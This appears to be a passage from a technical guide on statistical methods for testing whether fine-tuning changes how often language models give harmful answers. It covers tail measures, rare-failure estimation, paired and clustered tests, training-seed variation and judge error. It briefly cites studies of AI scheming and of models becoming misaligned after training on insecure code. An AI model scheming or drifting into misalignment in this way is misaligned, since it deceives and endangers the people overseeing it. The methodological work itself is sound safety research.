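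Published evaluations often report zero failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study of scheming that found no cases of one undesired behavior in 2,800 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.11%, or one in 900. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 would have required about 300,000 attempts without a failure.

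If neither model gives a severe answer in 200 prompts, that is weak evidence that nothing changed, because Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points.

Fisher's p-value is valid only if the tester chose the threshold before seeing the scores. Suppose two identical models have continuous scores, and the tester tries every threshold that leaves between 1 and 20 of the 400 pooled scores above it. At least one threshold will give a one-sided p-value of 0.05 or less in about 9.5% of evaluations, nearly twice the nominal 5%. A tester who wants to search for the best threshold can use a permutation test that repeats the whole search after every shuffle.

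### Quantiles and the mean of the worst scores

A high-quantile test fixes the share of prompts instead of the score. For example, it compares the two models' scores at the 0.98 quantile, usually with a bootstrap interval for the difference. With ratings or other coarse scores, the result can depend too much on which quantile is chosen. In the two-model example, the sample difference is 0.9 at both the 0.98 and the 0.99 quantile. At the 0.98 quantile, the 95% percentile-bootstrap interval runs from −0.1 to 0.9, because slightly more than 2.5% of the resamples contain fewer than five scores of 1. At the 0.99 quantile, the interval contains only 0.9.

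A quantile also provides no information about the scores beyond it. TVaR averages them. For a worst share a, it is

TVaR(a) = (1/a) × the area under the quantile curve from 1 − a to 1.

With 200 scores and a = 0.1, this is the mean of the 20 highest scores, which gives the averages of 0.1 and 0.5 found earlier.

The percentile bootstrap can be used to test the difference. The 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 0.7, and the difference is zero or below in 0.2% of the resamples. The evidence for an increase is strong, but the interval is wide because the estimate depends on few severe answers. A smaller share would leave even fewer, since the worst 1% of 200 prompts is only two scores.

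An upper limit on the scores can hide differences between very harmful models. *SHARP* combined its measures of social harm into a score between 0 and 1 and averaged the worst 5% of 901 prompts, or about 45 prompts. For ten of the 11 models, this average was between 0.96 and 1.00. *SHARP* therefore relies on the transformed score −log(1 − score), on which the same ten models ranged from 3.5 to 8.4. This transformation gives more weight to scores near 1. A score of 0.998 counts about 1.6 times as much as 0.98, and the tester has to decide whether the harm differs by that much.

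Even on this scale, bootstrap intervals did not separate some neighboring models, and *SHARP* recommends grouping models into risk tiers instead of ranking them all. Ranking by the worst-5% average instead of the mean reverses the order of only one pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Comparing every worst share

TVaR requires a choice of share, and a different share could give a different result. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, avoid this choice with tests of stochastic dominance, which compare two models over the whole range of shares. They assume that higher scores are better, so a tester has to reverse the sign of harm scores before using their formulas. In terms of harm, there are two kinds of dominance:

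- The baseline is safer in the first-order sense if none of its quantiles is higher than the fine-tuned model's.
- The baseline is safer in the second-order sense if its TVaR is no higher for any worst share from 0 to 1.

First-order dominance implies second-order dominance. If the baseline has second-order dominance over the fine-tuned model, its mean harm is no higher, because TVaR with a share of 1 is the mean. Its expected harm is also no higher when harm is measured by any increasing, convex function of the score, such as its square. With these functions, each step up the scale adds at least as much harm as the one before.

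In the two-model example, neither model is safer in the first-order sense, because the quantile curves cross. But the baseline is safer in the second-order sense, because its TVaR is lower for every share below one half and equal to the fine-tuned model's for larger shares. This explains why squaring the scores earlier made the fine-tuned model look worse, while taking square roots reversed the result. Second-order dominance requires the first result but allows the second, because the square root isn't convex.

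Sample curves often cross slightly even when the population curves don't, so Nitsure and colleagues measure how far the data depart from dominance. Their violation ratio is

(sum of squared differences in the wrong direction) / (sum of all squared differences),

where the sums are integrals over all shares. The first-order ratio uses differences between quantiles, and the second-order ratio uses differences in a × TVaR(a). A ratio of 0 means complete dominance and 1 means dominance in the opposite direction. For the claim that the baseline is safer in the example, the first-order ratio is (0.45 × 0.1²) / (0.45 × 0.1² + 0.05 × 0.9²) = 0.1, and the second-order ratio is 0.

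The test has three steps.

1. Fix the largest acceptable ratio, below one half. Nitsure and colleagues use 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4.
2. Calculate the sample ratio and estimate its standard error with a bootstrap.
3. Conclude that the baseline is safer if the ratio plus 1.645 standard errors is no larger than the limit.

For ranking several models, they also give a version without a chosen limit, which for two models is the same as a limit of one half. (The algorithm printed in the paper divides the bootstrap standard deviation by √n. That standard deviation is already the standard error, so the extra division would make the margin much too small.)

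The theory behind the test assumes that scores have a smooth probability density, so it doesn't cover ratings or many refusals that all score 0. The second-order ratio can also be unstable when the means are close. If the baseline sample in the example is evenly split and the fine-tuned sample has seven or fewer ones, which happens in about a fifth of evaluations, the ratio exceeds one half and favors the fine-tuned model. The ratio covers every share up to 1, so a small chance difference in the means can outweigh a large difference in the worst answers. A tester who cares mainly about severe answers may do better with TVaR at one share fixed in advance.

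Nitsure and colleagues used eight automatic measures to compare how well 12 models followed instructions. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, which counts wins over other models but ignores the margins, and last by second-order dominance. They also compared the toxicity of five models on about 20,000 prompts, with ten completions per prompt. First-order and second-order dominance ranked the models identically on the combined prompts, but the ranking on toxic prompts depended on which text they scored. Llama 2 70B ranked fourth when they scored only the completion and first when they scored the prompt and completion together.

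### Tail size and tail shape

Exceedance rates measure how common severe scores are, and TVaR measures how high they are on average. Tail shape describes how quickly exceedances become rarer as the threshold rises. Two models could have the same share of scores above 0.5 and the same mean above it, but one could produce the most extreme scores more often.

Extreme value theory describes shape with the generalized Pareto distribution. For many kinds of data, the amount y by which a score exceeds a high threshold approximately follows

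P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ, the tail index, sets the shape. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). In that case, 0.7% of the exceedances lie more than 5σ above the threshold. With ξ = 0.5, the share is 8%, and the tail is called heavy. With ξ = −0.2, the distribution ends at exactly 5σ, so no scores lie beyond it.

The tester chooses a threshold, such as the 0.95 quantile, and fits ξ and σ to the scores above it by maximum likelihood. In large samples, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√m, where m is the number of exceedances, provided that ξ is above −0.5. For two models with m exceedances each, detecting a difference Δ with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level requires

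m ≥ 15.7 (1 + ξ)² / Δ².

Zhou gives these requirements for ξ near 0 and a threshold at the 0.95 quantile:

| Difference in ξ | Exceedances per model | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

The 313 prompts of StrongREJECT would provide about 16 exceedances, far too few for any of these differences.

### Five checks on a tail-shape claim

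Zhou tested whether tail shape adds anything to the mean and TVaR. The study used four open models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. Each completed 30,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* once, and Detoxify scored the completions. Before these runs, Zhou fixed five checks that a pair of models had to pass:

1. Equivalent means: the 95% bootstrap interval for the difference in means lies within ±0.10 on the logit scale, which is log(score/(1 − score)).
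2. Equivalent tail size: the same interval for TVaR, over the worst tenth, lies within ±0.20.
3. Enough data: each model has at least 500 exceedances.
4. Goodness of fit: an Anderson–Darling test doesn't reject the generalized Pareto distribution at the 5% level.
5. Stability: ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by 0.02 in quantile.

A pair that passed would count as different in shape only if the 95% intervals for ξ did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10. No pair met all these conditions, but the checks revealed several misleading results.

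The first came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, which compared Qwen with a copy whose input embeddings contained random noise. The estimates of ξ were 0.69 and 0.97, a difference of 0.28, and the goodness-of-fit check passed, but each estimate used only 100 exceedances. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. The pilot result was weak evidence even before the larger run, because the difference was only about 1.1 standard errors by the standard-error formula and the two intervals overlapped widely.

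The second misleading result was a heavy tail in all four models, with estimates from 0.91 to 1.21 at the 0.95 quantile. A score that can't exceed 1 can't have a truly heavy tail, and the fit failed the goodness-of-fit check for three of the models. At the 0.99 quantile, the estimate for Mistral-Nemo was −1.01 because many of its highest scores clustered just below 1. After Zhou converted the scores to the logit scale, the fit passed for all four models at this quantile, and the estimates ranged from −0.18 to 0.00, which indicates light tails.

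Zhou attributes both errors to the upper limit on the scores, but the proof in the paper covers only the estimates near −1. A short calculation explains the heavy-looking tails. If the logit's excess over the threshold is exponential with mean σ, the logit has a light tail. The probability that the odds, score/(1 − score), exceed c times their value at the threshold is then c^(−1/σ), which is a heavy tail with index σ. Most of the toxicity scores were far below 1, where the odds and the score are almost equal, so the scores would look heavy-tailed until they approached the limit. Tail shape therefore depends on the measurement scale, and a tester should fix the scale before comparing models.

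The third misleading result appeared when Zhou tried five thresholds on the logit scale. At the 0.97 quantile, the shape estimates for Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139, their intervals did not overlap, and the first four checks passed. But the stability check failed because Qwen's estimate changed too much at neighboring thresholds. A tester who had used only the 0.97 quantile could have reported the difference in shape as real.

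For the final comparison, Zhou chose the 0.99 quantile after seeing the data, because the fit passed there for every model. Of the six pairs, only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B met the equivalence conditions, and their shape parameters ξ differed by 0.095, with overlapping intervals. Two other pairs had equivalent means but not equivalent TVaR, and the three pairs with Mistral-Nemo differed on both. Halving the tolerances left no equivalent pairs. Doubling them gave three, none of which differed in shape by the required amount.

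This is weak evidence that tail shape adds nothing. One percent of 30,000 prompts is 300 exceedances, fewer than the 500 the third check requires. With so few, a simple test would detect a true difference of 0.10 only about a quarter of the time. The stability check can't run in full either, because no quantile lies 0.02 above 0.99. Zhou fairly describes the result as finding no sufficiently large effect in the one pair available.

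Zhou also tested the pass criteria on simulated data with known values of ξ. With 1,500 exceedances, the criteria detected a difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials but a difference of 0.10 in only about 46%, so a tester needs more data than the table suggests. The protocol has yet to confirm a real difference between language models. The study covered only one set of prompts. On a second type of score, based on the text's improbability under another model, the generalized Pareto fit failed for every model. For routine comparisons before and after fine-tuning, exceedance rates and TVaR are more practical because they need much less data and don't depend on a fitted curve.

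### Failures too rare to count

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 answers, even an exceedance test may have no failures to count from either model. One solution is importance sampling, in which the tester samples from a modified model that fails more often and weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* creates the modified model by pushing the original's internal activations in a harmful direction. The tester can also generate only the first part of an answer with the modified model and the rest with the original, which keeps sampling closer to the original model and makes the weights less variable.

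Reichherzer and colleagues instead use the change that fine-tuning made. Their three-step method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), is for fine-tuning that makes a failure rarer. It estimates how often a model fails when it answers the same prompt many times, not the share of prompts with a severe score.

**Amplify.** For each possible next token, ALE calculates the difference d between its log-probability under the baseline and under the fine-tuned model. It then samples from an artificial model with

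log-probability = baseline log-probability + α × d − a constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to 0 gives the baseline, −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and positive values reverse the effect of fine-tuning and continue past the baseline. Suppose an unsafe token has a probability of 1% under the baseline and 0.1% under the fine-tuned model. Its probability is then about 9% with α = 1 and 51% with α = 2.

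The log of the failure rate often rises in a nearly straight line with α, then flattens as the rate approaches 100%. In the **locate** step, ALE looks for the anchor, which is the highest α on the straight part. To save labels, it samples answers at many values of α and measures only how far their distribution has moved from the baseline's, which doesn't require a judge. It converts these distances into a rough failure curve and looks for a stretch with a constant slope.

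**Estimate.** A judge labels n new answers from the anchor, usually 1,024, and finds m failures. ALE also needs the slope of the log failure rate. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so this slope equals the average rate at which the log-probability of a failing answer changes with α. For each failure, ALE calculates that rate from the token probabilities:

sum over tokens of (d for the chosen token − the average d at that position).

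The slope is the mean of these sums over the m failures. The estimated failure rate at another value β is

(m/n) × exp((β − anchor) × slope).

In one test, the models had to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. At an anchor of 4.5, the judge found 124 failures in 1,024 answers, or 12.1%. With an illustrative slope of 1.5, the formula would give a rate of about 0.014% for the baseline and 0.003% for the fine-tuned model.

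The extrapolation assumes that the log failure rate follows a straight line from the anchor to the two models. ALE also requires the full token probabilities of both models and a shared tokenizer. It gives no extrapolated estimate if more than half the anchor answers fail, if fewer than two fail, or if the slope isn't positive. As a check, it applies importance sampling to the same failures. This doesn't assume a straight line, but it can miss kinds of failure that the amplified model rarely produces.

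### How accurate ALE is

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on versions of Qwen3-8B that they had fine-tuned to write secure code. They compared its extrapolated estimates with direct counts for 41 targets, each a combination of model and prompt with at least five counted failures. The model completed a short expression in 29 of these targets and wrote a whole function in the other 12. The estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41.

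The table gives the typical error as a factor in either direction. The last method is importance sampling from an amplified model that the researchers selected with a labeled pilot.

| Method | Median error, expressions | Median error, functions | Largest error, functions | Labeled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE, extrapolation | 1.36 | 1.39 | about 8 | 21,500 |
| ALE, importance sampling | 1.35 | 1.30 | about 80 | 21,500 |
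| Importance sampling with a pilot | 1.19 | 1.42 | about 60 | 76,800 |

The typical errors are similar, but importance sampling sometimes failed badly on functions. In the worst case, the amplified sample contained none of the programs found among the directly counted failures, while extrapolation was off by a factor of only 1.3. ALE's advantage over the pilot method is mainly in labeling, because the total numbers of answers generated were similar, about 69,000 for ALE and 77,000 for the pilot method.

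These results may be somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose the function tasks by hand, and many of the direct counts contain so few failures that they are also uncertain. In another task, 698 of the 1,024 anchor answers failed, and extrapolation would have overestimated the two rates by factors of 11 and 71. ALE gave no estimate there because of the 50% limit, but the researchers added that limit after collecting the task's direct counts. They also acknowledge that the evidence covers only one base model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

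ALE also can't replace a test for whether the failure rate changed, because it only estimates the size of a change whose direction is already known. Dividing the baseline estimate by the fine-tuned one cancels the anchor's failure rate and leaves exp(slope). Since ALE requires a positive slope, this ratio is always above 1, so the extrapolation can only show that fine-tuning made the failure rarer. A tester studying training that may have increased harm would reverse the direction of amplification, and the method could then show only an increase. On the function tasks, ALE gave estimates for six pairs of models with direct counts for both models. The estimated ratio was 0.6 to 3.8 times the counted ratio for five pairs and about 12 times for the sixth.

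Very low failure rates also depend heavily on the judge. In a task about loading untrusted files, two of the direct counts gave failure rates of about one in 10,000. All 13 failures in those counts came from code that used the safe loading function but did not handle an error as the benchmark required, and none showed the security flaw the task was meant to detect.

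## Shared prompts, repeated answers, training seeds and judge errors

The tests so far assume that each score is an independent and correct measurement. Real evaluations often break this assumption. Both models usually answer the same prompts, a model may answer each prompt several times, the fine-tuned model is one of many that the same training could have produced, and the judge makes mistakes.

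### What shared prompts do to the standard error

If both models answer the same n prompts, the tester can subtract the two scores on each prompt and analyze the differences. The standard error of the mean difference is then

√((varX + varY − 2 × correlation × sdX × sdY) / n).

When the two models answer separate prompts, the standard error has no correlation term. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.2, the correlation on shared prompts is 0.6 and each model answers 200 prompts. The standard error is √(0.08/200) = 0.020 with separate prompts and √(0.032/200), or about 0.013, with shared ones. Matching that precision with separate prompts would take 500 per model.

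In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calls the reduction in variance from pairing scores by question "free", because two models' scores on the same questions are likely to correlate positively even if the models are unrelated. The reduction comes only from the models' tendency to score high or low on the same prompts, since the random variation in one model's answers is unrelated to that in the other's. If random variation between answers to the same prompt makes up half the variance of each model's single-answer scores, a correlation of 0.6 between the models' expected scores becomes 0.3 between their single-answer scores.

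Pairing can reduce the standard error only slightly for harm scores. The question-by-question comparison described earlier found a correlation of about 0.3 between scores before and after fine-tuning, which would lower the standard error above only to 0.017. The reduction is even smaller when one model's scores vary much more than the other's. In the 17-of-200 example, if both models answered the same prompts and all 17 scores of 1 fell on prompts where the baseline scored 0.1, the correlation would be 0.3. The standard error would fall only from 0.0201 to 0.0190, because nearly all the variance comes from the fine-tuned model. If the baseline refused everything, its scores would have no variance and pairing would not change the standard error.

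*Bioalignment* (Northen and Wang, 2026) provides a real example in which pairing brought no gain. It measured how strongly a small Llama model preferred biological to synthetic engineering solutions on 50 prompts, before and after fine-tuning. The mean rose by 0.132, with a paired t of 4.23 and an effect size of 0.87 pooled standard deviations. These figures imply a correlation of about −0.06 between the before and after scores, so a test for independent samples would have given nearly the same t. Pairing is still a sensible default because it loses almost no power when the correlation is zero.

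### Tests for paired scores

The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error and uses n − 1 degrees of freedom. It is a one-sample test on the differences, so Johnson's correction applies directly, with g calculated from their skewness. In the paired 17-of-200 case, 17 differences are 0.9, 83 are −0.1 and 100 are 0. The paired t is 1.84, with a one-sided p-value of 0.033. Johnson's correction raises the statistic to 2.10 and lowers the p-value to 0.018.

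The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the nonzero differences by absolute size. Its null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero, not just that their mean is zero. Fine-tuning that improves many answers slightly and ruins a few produces very asymmetric differences. Here the 83 small improvements have an average rank of 42, and the 17 large increases in harm have an average rank of 92. The positive ranks sum to 17 × 92 = 1,564, against 2,525 expected under the null, and the standardized statistic is −3.6. The test result is a highly significant fall in harm, although mean harm rose from 0.05 to 0.085. *The robusTest package* (2022), which describes software for better-calibrated versions of common tests, notes that the limits of standard tests, especially so-called nonparametric ones, are not always clear to users.

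For yes-or-no labels, the corresponding method is McNemar's test. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the fine-tuned model's answer is harmful, and c the number on which only the baseline's is. If the two harm rates are equal, b and c have the same expected value, and b follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and a probability of one half. The example near the beginning with six differing prompts used the exact McNemar test. For larger counts, the tester can compare (b − c)²/(b + c) with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

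Suppose the baseline answers 20 of 200 prompts harmfully and the fine-tuned model answers 32 harmfully, with 18 prompts in common. Then b, the number of prompts that only the fine-tuned model answers harmfully, is 14, and c, the number that only the baseline does, is 2. The one-sided exact p-value is 137/65,536, or about 0.002. Fisher's test, which treats the answers as two independent samples, gives about 0.05. Both models answer the 18 shared prompts harmfully, so those prompts don't help determine which model is worse.

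Permutation tests also have a paired form, which works with any statistic. Instead of shuffling all the scores together, the tester flips a coin for each prompt to decide whether to swap the two models' scores. The test is exact if swapping the scores on a prompt would not change their joint distribution. For a difference in means, swapping is the same as randomly reversing the signs of the paired differences. This avoids the variance error of ordinary shuffling because it keeps the size of each difference, so the spread of the swapped means is right whenever the true mean difference is zero. It doesn't correct for skewness, and its p-value in the 17-of-200 case is about 0.035. For TVaR or another summary that isn't a mean, the test is exact only under the stronger hypothesis that swapping leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts, keeping both scores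 together, is a useful check.

A judge may also give each answer several scores, such as toxicity, deception and illegality. *A new non-parametric test for multivariate paired data* (2020) applies the same swapping principle to these scores. It links similar observations and counts the links within each model's sample. An unusually large total indicates a difference in means, while an imbalance between the two counts indicates a difference in spread.

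### Paired variances

Shared prompts also invalidate the usual tests of spread, which assume that the two sample variances are independent. The Pitman–Morgan test uses the sum S = X + Y and the difference D = Y − X on each prompt. Their covariance is Var(Y) − Var(X), so the variances are equal exactly when S and D are uncorrelated. If r is the sample correlation between them, the statistic is

t = r√((n − 2)/(1 − r²)),

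with n − 2 degrees of freedom. *Robust approach for comparing two dependent normal populations through Wald-type tests* (2022) notes that the test is the best unbiased one for its purpose, a result that belongs to normal data. When the paper replaced 5% to 20% of its simulated data with heavier-tailed values, a robust alternative controlled the error rate better.

The plain version can be unreliable for harm scores. Suppose two identical models each score 1 on 5% of 200 prompts, independently, and 0 on the rest. The correlation between S and D then varies about three times as much as the formula assumes, and the nominal 5% test rejects about half the time. *The Morgan-Pitman Test of Equality of Variances* (Arratia, Cabaña and colleagues, 2025) recommends regressing D on S and dividing the slope by a standard error called HC4, which allows the size of the errors to vary between observations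 and gives extra weight to the errors of influential ones. In this example, HC4 brings the rejection rate back to about 5%.

### When independent-sample tests remain right

Welch's test and the other independent-sample methods are correct when each model answers its own random set of prompts, as in the two-model example. They are also the only option when a developer publishes only a mean and standard error, without scores for individual prompts.

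If the prompts are shared and the scores correlate positively, Welch's test is valid but has less power than the paired test. With the standard deviations of 0.2 and the correlation of 0.6 above, it would detect a true rise of 0.035 in 37% of evaluations, compared with 79% for the paired test. If the correlation were negative, Welch's test would reject too often.

Pairing can also change the quantity being estimated. The relative effect compares scores from two random prompts, whereas the paired version measures how often the fine-tuned model is worse on the same prompt. In the paired 17-of-200 case, the relative effect is 0.31 and the paired version is 0.34. The difference in means is the same with or without pairing.

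A paired comparison can use only prompts that have an answer under both conditions. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, switched the reasoning mode of four Qwen3 models on and off, and some runs produced no final answer. Across all recorded answers, reasoning raised the unsafe rate by 5.7, 9.1, 2.5 and 1.7 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. On prompts with an answer in both modes, the increases were 6.2, 9.2, 3.2 and 1.7 points. Limiting the comparison to these prompts made little difference here, but the difference could easily be larger if fine-tuning made a model fail to finish its answers. Latif and colleagues therefore also recommend reporting the share of recorded answers, and they don't treat a missing answer as a refusal.

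### Several answers to each prompt

Ten answers to one prompt are less informative than ten answers to ten prompts, because a prompt that elicits one harmful answer tends to elicit others. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. If each of m answers has the same variance and any two answers to a prompt have correlation ρ, clustering multiplies the variance of the mean by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so an evaluation with 200 prompts and 2,000 answers is only as precise as one with 364 independent answers. A tester who ignored the correlation when comparing two models on separate prompts would reject a true null hypothesis about 40% of the time at the nominal 5% level.

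Miller gives a standard error that estimates the correlation from the data. If s is the score of one answer, s̄ the overall mean and n the total number of answers, it is

SE clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)),

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum covers every ordered pair of different scores in the same cluster. With ten answers per prompt, each cluster has 90 such pairs. If the correlation is 0.5, they add 4.5 times the ordinary variance, which gives the factor of 5.5 again.

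Miller derives the clustered standard error formula for related questions, such as several questions about one passage. On real benchmarks, clustered standard errors were 3.05 times the ordinary ones for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and 1.88 times for MGSM, which has each math problem in several languages. The ratio was only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. For repeated answers, Miller recommends averaging the scores on each prompt and calculating the standard error from those averages. With the same number of answers per prompt, this gives practically the same result as the clustered formula.

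To compare two models on shared prompts, the tester averages the scores of each model's answers to each prompt, subtracts one model's average from the other's, and treats the differences as paired data. The values in the next table are for 200 prompts, a standard deviation of 0.2 for single-answer scores, a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, and a correlation of 0.6 between the models' expected scores.

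| Answers per prompt | Analysis | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | independent samples | 0.0200 |
| 1 | paired | 0.0167 |
| 10 | 2,000 answers per model, treated as independent | 0.0063 |
| 10 | averaged per prompt, independent samples | 0.0148 |
| 10 | averaged per prompt, paired | 0.0100 |

The value of 0.0063 is wrong, and a test that used it would give a false finding in about a fifth of evaluations. The last row is right for shared prompts. Adding more answers per prompt would help little, since the standard error can't fall below about 0.009 without more prompts.

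If prompts come in groups, such as paraphrases of one question, the cluster is the whole group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. Standard errors that small would raise a nominal 5% false positive rate to between 24% and 43%. The Python library *evalci* (2026) runs paired and clustered comparisons directly on the output of common evaluation tools.

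Haseeb and Tahir measured misalignment rates for three fine-tuned models, each from 1,344 answers, eight per prompt. The finance model's rate exceeds the medical model's by 7.7 percentage points, which is 4.4 standard errors if all the answers are independent. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the gap is only about 2.1 standard errors, before any gain from pairing the two models' results by prompt. The true correlation is unknown, but one could estimate it from the per-prompt rates.

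Clustering also weakens claims that failures are absent. If a model gives no severe answers in 2,000 attempts, the 3/n rule suggests a rate below 0.15%. If those attempts are ten answers to each of 200 prompts, the upper limit for new prompts of the same kind is between 0.15% and 1.5%.

Fine-tuning can also change how much a model's answers vary. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions repeatedly and found that narrowly fine-tuned models often contradicted themselves, while frontier models rarely did. One answer per prompt may therefore be adequate for the baseline but not for the fine-tuned model. Setting the sampling temperature (which controls the randomness of the answers) to zero is a poor solution because it can increase the variance between prompts. In an example from Miller, the prompts' probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly from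 0 to 1. At a temperature of zero, each prompt's score becomes exactly 0 or 1, which triples the variance between prompts. The tester would also be measuring the model at a setting that users may never encounter.

### A checkpoint or a training recipe

The tests above are sufficient for a developer deciding whether to release a checkpoint (one saved version of a model), because the decision concerns only that checkpoint. A researcher who writes that "training on this dataset makes models more harmful" is making a claim about a recipe, meaning the base model, data and settings together. Rerunning the recipe with another random seed changes the order of the data and other chance elements of training, which produces a different checkpoint. The unit of observation for a claim about the recipe is therefore the training run, so one fine-tuned model gives a sample size of one.

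Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much such details matter. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with five seeds and five epochs (passes through the data) for each combination. They also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, for a total of 150 checkpoints. They gave each model 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and defined the harm score as the share it fulfilled.

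- **Seeds.** In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs scored 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.
- **Epochs.** The harm score rose or stayed at its higher level as training on the two datasets continued.
- **Temperature.** The average score of the Llama models was always higher at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges over seeds overlapped considerably. The Mistral models showed no clear effect.
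- **Repeated evaluation.** Five evaluations of one fine-tuned model at a temperature of 0.7 generally varied more than five evaluations of its baseline.

With 440 prompts, an independent-sample test of 0.73 against 0.82 gives a z-statistic of 3.2 and a p-value of about 0.001. The two checkpoints probably differ in harmfulness, but they come from the same recipe. A researcher who had used a different safety method in each run could have attributed the whole nine-point gap to the method. The gap was the largest in the study, so it overstates the usual variation, and at a temperature of 0.7 some of it comes from random sampling of answers.

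Even a smaller seed effect can make equally harmful recipes appear to differ. Suppose seeds give the score a standard deviation of three points, and evaluating each model on a separate set of 440 prompts adds sampling error with a standard deviation of two points. If two recipes are equally harmful on average, comparing one run of each would give a significant difference 28% of the time. With 10,000 prompts per model, the rate would rise to 79%, because the larger samples would make the chance difference between the two runs easier to detect.

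Several runs solve this problem. To compare a recipe with a fixed baseline, the tester can calculate the mean change for each seed and use a one-sample t-test on those means. With a standard deviation of three points across seeds, five runs need a mean rise of 3.7 points for two-sided significance, three runs need 7.5 points, and two runs need 27. These thresholds apply to the particular set of prompts. If the claim extends to new prompts as well, the variance of the mean change is

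seed variance / runs + prompt variance / prompts + remaining variance / (runs × prompts).

Here the prompt variance is how much the average change varies from prompt to prompt. Adding prompts reduces the last two terms but not the first.

Fraser and colleagues found that training on the original Dolly or Alpaca answers made both models substantially more harmful. A single run is enough to detect effects that large. Single-run comparisons between two fine-tuning methods are much less reliable, because the difference between the methods can easily be smaller than the spread across seeds. Fraser and colleagues suggest that reviewers weigh one run on each of five models against five runs on one model.

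Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used two seeds for each of 12 open models. They trained every model on insecure and on secure code, and tested the difference in alignment so that general effects of fine-tuning would cancel. Two models had a significant effect with both seeds, and three with only one:

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06, significant | 4.42, significant |
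| Qwen3-235B | 1.02, significant | 1.21, significant |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99, not significant | 2.06, significant |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34, not significant | 2.29, significant |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34, not significant | 1.00, significant |

The numbers are points of lost alignment on a scale from 0 to 10. A study with only the second seed would have counted five affected models instead of two. But the mixed results don't prove that the seeds had different effects. All three effects were positive in both runs, and an estimate can cross the significance threshold by chance. If each run had 60% power, requiring significance in both would detect a real effect only 36% of the time. Averaging the two runs and reporting the spread between them uses the data better.

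Many studies have only one run. Domingues and colleagues used one seed for each of 104 combinations of model and dataset because more seeds would have required much more computing, and they list this as a limitation. The number of seeds needed depends on the measure. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds and found a range of 7.7 percentage points in accuracy, larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that it tested. It estimates that about 11 seeds per recipe would be needed to detect its largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. But the language and length of the model's reasoning barely changed between seeds. Seed variation in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to seed variation in harm, which the tester has to measure directly.

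The choice of checkpoint within a run also adds variation. In Northen and Wang's Llama run, the preference score rose from −0.141 to +0.063 in 200 training steps, then moved between −0.052 and +0.063 over the next 900. A tester should choose the stopping point before looking at the harm scores.

Even with many training seeds, the results support claims only about the base model and fine-tuning method used. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on harmless conversations and evaluated 235 fine-tuned versions. Safety fell most for Gemma and rose slightly for Qwen. Methods that insert small trainable modules into the model were generally safer than methods that train only an artificial prompt.

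### How a judge can create a change

A judge that labels answers as harmful or harmless can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags. The rate that the tester observes is

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate.

If the judge has the same error rates for both models, the observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity − false-positive rate). A sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% would shrink a true rise of ten points to 8.8 points. The test would lose some power, but two models with equal true rates would still have equal observed rates.

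The danger comes from error rates that change with the model. Suppose 5% of answers are harmful both before and after fine-tuning, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% throughout. For the baseline, its false-positive rate is 2%. After fine-tuning, a fifth of the harmless answers are incoherent. The judge flags 30% of those and 2% of the others, so its false-positive rate is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 7.6%. The observed rates are:

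- baseline: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.4%
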